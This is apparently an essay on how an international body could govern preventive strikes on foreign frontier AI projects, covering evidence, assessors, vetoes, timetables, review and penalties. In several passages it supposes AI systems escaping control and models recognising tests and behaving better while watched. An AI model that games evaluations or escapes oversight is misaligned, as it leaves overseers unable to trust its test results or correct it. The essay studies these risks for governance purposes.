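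Engineers inside a project may know more about it than any foreign government. They should be able to send evidence to the body confidentially, but one employee, who may be mistaken or hold a grudge, should not be able to start proceedings alone that could end in an attack. The UN secretary-general can already alert the Security Council to threats to peace, and could bring a case based on such evidence.

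Every case should begin with a request for an inspection. If A could ask for force from the start, B would have little reason to let anyone in.

### What each side must disclose

To protect its spies, A could publish its reasons in general terms and give the rest of its evidence to independent assessors in closed session.

The assessors would need separate evidence for each of A's four claims about the project's scale, its capability, loss of control and the likely result. They would also need to know where each report came from, to avoid counting one informant twice. A should have to disclose its own analysts' dissents and anything that favours B, just as prosecutors in many countries must give the defence evidence that helps the accused.

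A would also have to disclose its plan, including how long it expects a strike to delay B, what it would do with that time, and who would probably die. No procedure can make people liable to attack, so Lee's objection in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* still applies. The assessors would therefore need to know who works in the target building.

B would have to disclose its test results, its record of safety incidents and the size of its training runs. It could keep its code and model secret at first. In return, B should learn enough about the accusation to answer it.

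### Who assesses the evidence

Diplomats on the Security Council vote as their governments tell them to. Judges are good at testing evidence but know little about training runs. Scientists can evaluate a training run, but many of them have worked for the companies concerned, and they disagree widely about the danger.

Scientists and judges could report on the facts together and leave states to decide how to respond. Because the assessors would never vote on force, they could report a danger with less fear of starting a war. Experts from A and B could explain the evidence but should not sign the report.

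The choice of experts could still determine the result. Suppose that 40% of qualified experts would call B's project dangerous, and that nine are drawn at random as assessors. A majority of the nine would call it dangerous about 27% of the time, even though most experts disagree. Requiring seven votes out of nine would reduce this to 2.5%. But if 80% of experts thought the project dangerous, the assessors would fall short of seven votes about 26% of the time. They should therefore publish each member's estimate for each claim, so that states can see how divided they are.

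### What majority decides, and who must stand aside

A government with its own frontier project gains if a rival's project fails, and the rival's government will defend its project whether or not it is safe, so neither should judge the case. But if the two governments are the United States and China, either can veto a Security Council resolution on it.

States could keep the Security Council veto unchanged, which would protect Chinese and American projects completely. They could require both parties to the dispute to abstain, but neither China nor the United States is likely to give up its veto over an attack on itself. They could also turn to the UN General Assembly, which has claimed since 1950 that it may recommend collective measures, including force, when a veto blocks the Council. A two-thirds vote there would show wide support, but the Assembly's recommendation would not make an unlawful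 strike lawful.

A better option would be to remove the veto from only some decisions. Buchanan and Keohane proposed in *The Preventive Use of Force* that the Council treat votes on the later review as procedural and so exempt from the veto. The Council could agree in advance to do the same for votes on whether an AI project needs inspecting and whether a government has refused inspectors. The United States and China might accept this because each would gain access to the other's projects.

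The Security Council veto should still apply to the use of force. It prevents the Council from authorising an attack on a nuclear power, which could itself cause a disaster. The procedure therefore could not authorise a strike on what may be the most dangerous projects, and states would have to rely on inspections, publicity and trade limits, which might fail.

If B is a weaker state, A may win the vote because other governments depend on A for trade or protection. A should abstain, and approval should require two-thirds of the remaining votes, including most of those cast by states outside A's alliances. Many of the voting states will have interests of their own. Taiwan and South Korea make advanced chips, the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and several Gulf states host foreign data centres. Excluding all of them would leave few states that know much about AI, so they should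 be allowed to vote, but only after declaring their interests.

Some governments will want another forum in case the Security Council blocks them. Buchanan and Keohane considered a coalition of democracies for humanitarian intervention, and required it to wait until the Council had failed to act, then warn the Council so that it could reconsider. Any other body that hears a case about AI should follow the same rule.

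### How fast they must decide

A superintelligence might be weeks away when a state first has good evidence of danger. The following timetable would take three weeks.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A submits its case, and the body tells A and B to pause comparable training runs |
| 5 | B answers the accusation |
| 7 | Inspectors enter sites in both states |
| 17 | The assessors report on each of the four claims |
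| 21 | States vote |

International bodies can act within weeks if they already have staff and rules. On 8 November 2002 the Security Council ordered Iraq to readmit weapons inspectors, and they started work 19 days later. The UN had set up the inspectors' organisation almost three years earlier. Inspectors who already had the right to enter AI sites could start sooner.

The pause on day 0 matters most, because it keeps the danger from growing while the assessors work. International courts issue similar orders. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. The court ordered a delay the next day, but Arizona executed him anyway. B could ignore an order to pause just as easily. Both states would be more likely to obey if each could see that the other had paused.

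Waiting can be worthwhile even when time is short. Under the invented figures for A's strike, attacking immediately would save 123 million lives in expectation and cause 100 million deaths, a net gain of 23 million lives. Suppose A first waits three weeks for a second, independent assessment of B's project.

- There is a 38% chance (100 in 260) that the second assessment also finds the project dangerous. The probability of danger then rises from 31% to 64%, and the strike's net gain rises to 156 million lives.
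- There is a 62% chance that it does not. The probability of danger then falls to 10%, and the strike would cost more lives than it saved, so A would call it off.

Waiting is therefore worth 100/260 × 156 million, or 60 million lives, compared with 23 million for attacking immediately. The delay might make the strike less likely to work, but waiting would still be better unless it cut the strike's chance of averting the disaster from 25% to below about 16%.

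Three weeks would be too long if a system were already escaping. In that case, a few assessors on permanent call could, within hours, order B to stop the run and disconnect the data centre from outside networks. Their orders should expire after a few days unless the full body renews them. They should have no power to authorise an attack, because a government that wanted one would otherwise call every case an emergency. They should also act only on signs that control is failing, since there is time to use the full procedure when the fear is of domination.

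### Reviewing a disaster that never happened

*The future of preemption* (The American Interest, 2005) notes that the search of Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no active nuclear weapons programme and no stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons. Everyone could therefore see that the main claim behind the invasion had been false. A mistake about B might never come to light. If no system ever escapes, A can credit its strike. If B rebuilds and nothing goes wrong, A can say the delay gave engineers time to make the system safe. If investigators find fewer chips than A alleged, A can say B moved the rest. Reviewers therefore cannot rely on what happens after the strike to judge whether A was right.

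Reviewers can ask whether A's belief was reasonable when it acted. Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war, chaired by John Chilcot, read the secret intelligence and reported in 2016 that the government had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. A belief is also unreasonable if A could easily have checked it and chose not to, so a state that attacked without first asking for an inspection should normally fail the review. Chilcot's inquiry took seven years, and most of the ministers responsible had left office by the time it reported. A review of a strike on an AI project should have a deadline, perhaps of one year.

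After using force, a government could make its case look stronger by adding evidence to its file or deleting doubts from it. To prevent this, A should deposit the whole file with an independent custodian before it acts. If the file is too secret to hand over, A could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word.

Reviewers who share A's assumptions about AI may find its belief reasonable even if the assumptions are wrong. A should therefore also make predictions that investigators can check, such as how many chips the site holds, how large the training run is and whether the developers have switched off a safeguard. Suppose A makes ten unrelated predictions, each with 90% confidence, and only five are true. If 90% were the right level of confidence, five or fewer would be true only about once in 600 cases, so bad luck is an unlikely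 explanation. Reviewers would then have good reason to doubt A's judgment about loss of control too, although they could not check it directly.

Copies of B's records may survive a strike. Developers usually save partly trained versions of a model, called checkpoints, along with logs of its training and tests. B could regularly deposit encrypted copies with a custodian who could open them only with B's consent or on the body's order. But if the model is dangerous, every extra copy gives someone another chance to steal or run it, so the custodian would have to keep the copies offline under heavy guard.

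Neither side should benefit from destroying or withholding evidence. If A bombs the only copy of the test results, reviewers should presume that the results would have helped B. If B deletes the results or refuses to hand them over, reviewers should presume that they would have hurt B.

Investigators could test a surviving checkpoint on isolated computers. The tests are better at confirming danger than ruling it out, because some models can recognise a test and behave better during it. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in testing 40% of the time and a harmless one 5% of the time. Misbehaviour would raise the probability that B's project was dangerous from 31% to 78%, but good behaviour would lower it only to 22%. An unfinished model may also behave differently from the finished one, and finishing its training to find out would recreate the danger that A attacked B to prevent.

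Standing inspection is the best remedy because inspectors would have examined the project before anyone attacked it. Records made at the time can reveal a great deal later, as they did in South Africa, which built six nuclear bombs and secretly dismantled them before admitting this in 1993. IAEA inspectors could not see the bombs, but they compared production records from the enrichment plants with the uranium that South Africa still had, and found its account consistent. They succeeded because the government cooperated and had kept those records. Inspectors with regular access to B's project could keep similar records of its compute, checkpoints and safety tests.

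B will not accept standing inspection if it expects the reports to be used to target missiles. The agreement should therefore forbid attacks on any site that inspectors can enter freely. A state that attacked one anyway would fail the review automatically.

### Who conducts the review

The states that approved a strike will want to show that they were right, so other people should review it. Governments could appoint a new commission after each attack, with experts suited to the case, or keep a permanent list of reviewers. A permanent list is safer because it gives governments less chance to pick reviewers whose conclusions they can predict.

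Buchanan and Keohane would require intervening states to promise an independent body free access to the country where they intervene. States with troops there can keep that promise, but after a missile strike B would still control the site. The body could make B's compensation conditional on access, which would give B a reason to admit investigators it might otherwise turn away.

### Penalties

A damaged reputation is not enough to restrain powerful states for long. The American Interest argued in 2005 that the failures in Iraq had almost ruled out further wars of that kind. The United States bombed Iran in 2025 and attacked it again in 2026.

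Compensation can be a real penalty if someone can collect it. A UN commission paid out $52.4 billion for Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, mostly from a share of Iraq's oil revenue. It could collect that money because Iraq had lost the war and the Security Council controlled its oil exports. No one could collect from a great power this way, so it would have to put the money in escrow before it attacked.

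A might still be willing to pay compensation in exchange for a lead in AI. To remove that incentive, A should have to stop its own frontier training for as long as the strike delays B, and inspectors should verify that it has stopped. This should be a condition of approval, not a punishment, and should apply even if A was right. A state that only wanted to prevent an accident would lose little by agreeing, since its own project might cause the same accident.

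The remaining penalties should depend on what A did wrong:

- If A's belief was reasonable but mistaken, it should compensate everyone the strike harmed.
- If A was careless, it should also lose the right to bring cases for some years.
- If A lied, it should face sanctions as well, and its officials should face prosecution.

Prosecution is the least realistic of these. The International Criminal Court can try leaders for aggression, but it can try those of non-member states only if the Security Council refers the case. The United States and China are both non-members, and either could veto a referral.

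Buchanan and Keohane propose penalties for states that wrongly oppose an attack, but these do not suit AI because reviewers could rarely tell whether the objectors had been wrong. States should face penalties for lying about the facts, but not for voting against force.

### What existing bodies could contribute

No organisation could run this procedure as of late 2026, but several could do part of it or serve as models.

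| Body | What it could contribute | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Independent scientists from many countries | Access to projects, secret evidence and any role in military questions |
| Government AI security institutes | Experience in testing advanced models | Independence from their governments, and powers abroad |
| US–China channel | Quick questions and warnings between the two leading powers | Other states, inspectors and any power to decide |
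| IAEA | A model for inspection and for referring a state to the Security Council | Any mandate or measurements for AI |
| Kosovo Commission | A model for independent review | Power to obtain evidence or impose penalties |

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in 2025 and appointed the 40 members in February 2026 over American opposition. The members serve as individuals, not as government representatives, and summarise research on the opportunities and risks of AI. The panel could nominate assessors and publish agreed definitions before any dispute. It should not itself judge accusations between states, because governments would then fight over every appointment and the panel's ordinary scientific work would suffer.

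Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test new models, usually under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them. Their staff are among the few people outside those companies with the skills to inspect B's project. But B would see A's institute as part of A's government, so inspection teams would need members from several countries. An international network of such institutes has run joint tests since 2024, though China was not among its founders.

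The United States and China have made some progress between themselves. According to CNAS, their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for further talks. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the leaders' September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had already announced plans for an incident line. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The governments use different names for the subject, which Washington calls "super intelligence" and Beijing calls AI.

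Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, leads the American side in the talks. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange could be the most useful result for a future dispute, because if both governments had already accepted a test, neither could easily dismiss it when its own model failed. The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

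Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This agreement falls far short of inspection. Still, the incident channel could let A ask B about an alarming event within hours, and B's explanation might end a crisis before anyone considered force.

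The IAEA's experience is useful mainly for showing that inspectors need a right of entry, something to measure (which AI inspectors still lack), and a board that can report a state to the Security Council.

Sweden's prime minister set up the Kosovo Commission in 1999, soon after NATO's bombing ended. The commission shows that people outside a conflict can review it quickly, since Sweden was not then in NATO and the commission reported in little more than a year. But NATO had not agreed beforehand to accept its findings, and nobody had to pay if it found against them. The commission could also study actual expulsions and killings, while reviewers of A's strike would be investigating a harm that had not happened.

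### If no institution exists in time

Developers may build a superintelligence before states agree on any of this. President Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports. Critics can fairly question the value of a scheme that may not exist when it is needed.

One reply is that preventive force is illegitimate without such an institution, however strong the evidence. The lack of a court in a town does not give each resident the right to execute suspected murderers. This rule would also give powerful states a reason to build the institution, since they could not claim the right to use force without it. And a government that had blocked the institution could hardly use its absence as an excuse for acting alone. But if A is right about B's project, everyone might die because states had not finished negotiating a procedure,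 and most of those people would have had no say in the delay.

The other reply is that weaker checks must suffice, since even by Buchanan and Keohane's standard a legitimate institution can have serious flaws. A could assemble a temporary panel of states, including some friendly to B, and show them its evidence. It could also get its legislature's approval, deposit its file, put money in escrow and agree to a later review. But A might choose a panel it expected to agree. A weak check is worth something only if the panel could realistically refuse and A has promised to obey.

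Separating legitimacy from justification makes the two replies easier to reconcile. If a system in B were visibly escaping, and B could not stop it but a strike would, A might be justified in striking without anyone's approval. A would still lack the right to make that decision for everyone else, and should submit to review and penalties afterwards. Weaker checks can make a decision like this more legitimate than one A makes alone. They are most useful for measures that A can reverse, such as withholding chips. For a missile strike, A should need stronger evidence when the checks are weaker, because fewer people have had a chance to find its mistakes.

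### State A's case

If the full procedure existed and A submitted its proposal for a missile strike, the body would treat this as a request for an inspection and ask A to open its own data centres and pause comparable training. If A refused, the body would not consider its case further, and other governments would reasonably suspect that A mainly wanted to keep its lead.

If A agreed, the assessors would probably accept that B's project exists at the alleged scale. But A has only a suspicion about the system's capability and a general theory about loss of control, so the body should order an inspection and reject the strike.

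What happens next depends on B:

- If B admits inspectors and they find no serious danger, A has no case, though they should keep returning while the project grows.
- If they find that the system has repeatedly tried to escape and that the developers are carrying on regardless, the body should order B to stop.
- If B refuses to admit them, other states should withhold chips and consider sanctions.
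- If B defies an order to stop, and inspectors have shown that a catastrophe is close, states could consider disabling the project without killing anyone. A strike would come last, on an empty building after a warning, with A's own training halted and its money in escrow.

If B held a veto, the body could not authorise the last of these steps, and A would have to rely on pressure and negotiation.

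Even without the procedure, A can do much of this. It can ask B for an inspection, offer one in return, pause its own training and show its evidence to governments that are not its allies. A has a year and has done none of these things, so it cannot claim that the lack of an institution forces it to attack. Its proposed strike would be illegitimate with or without the procedure.
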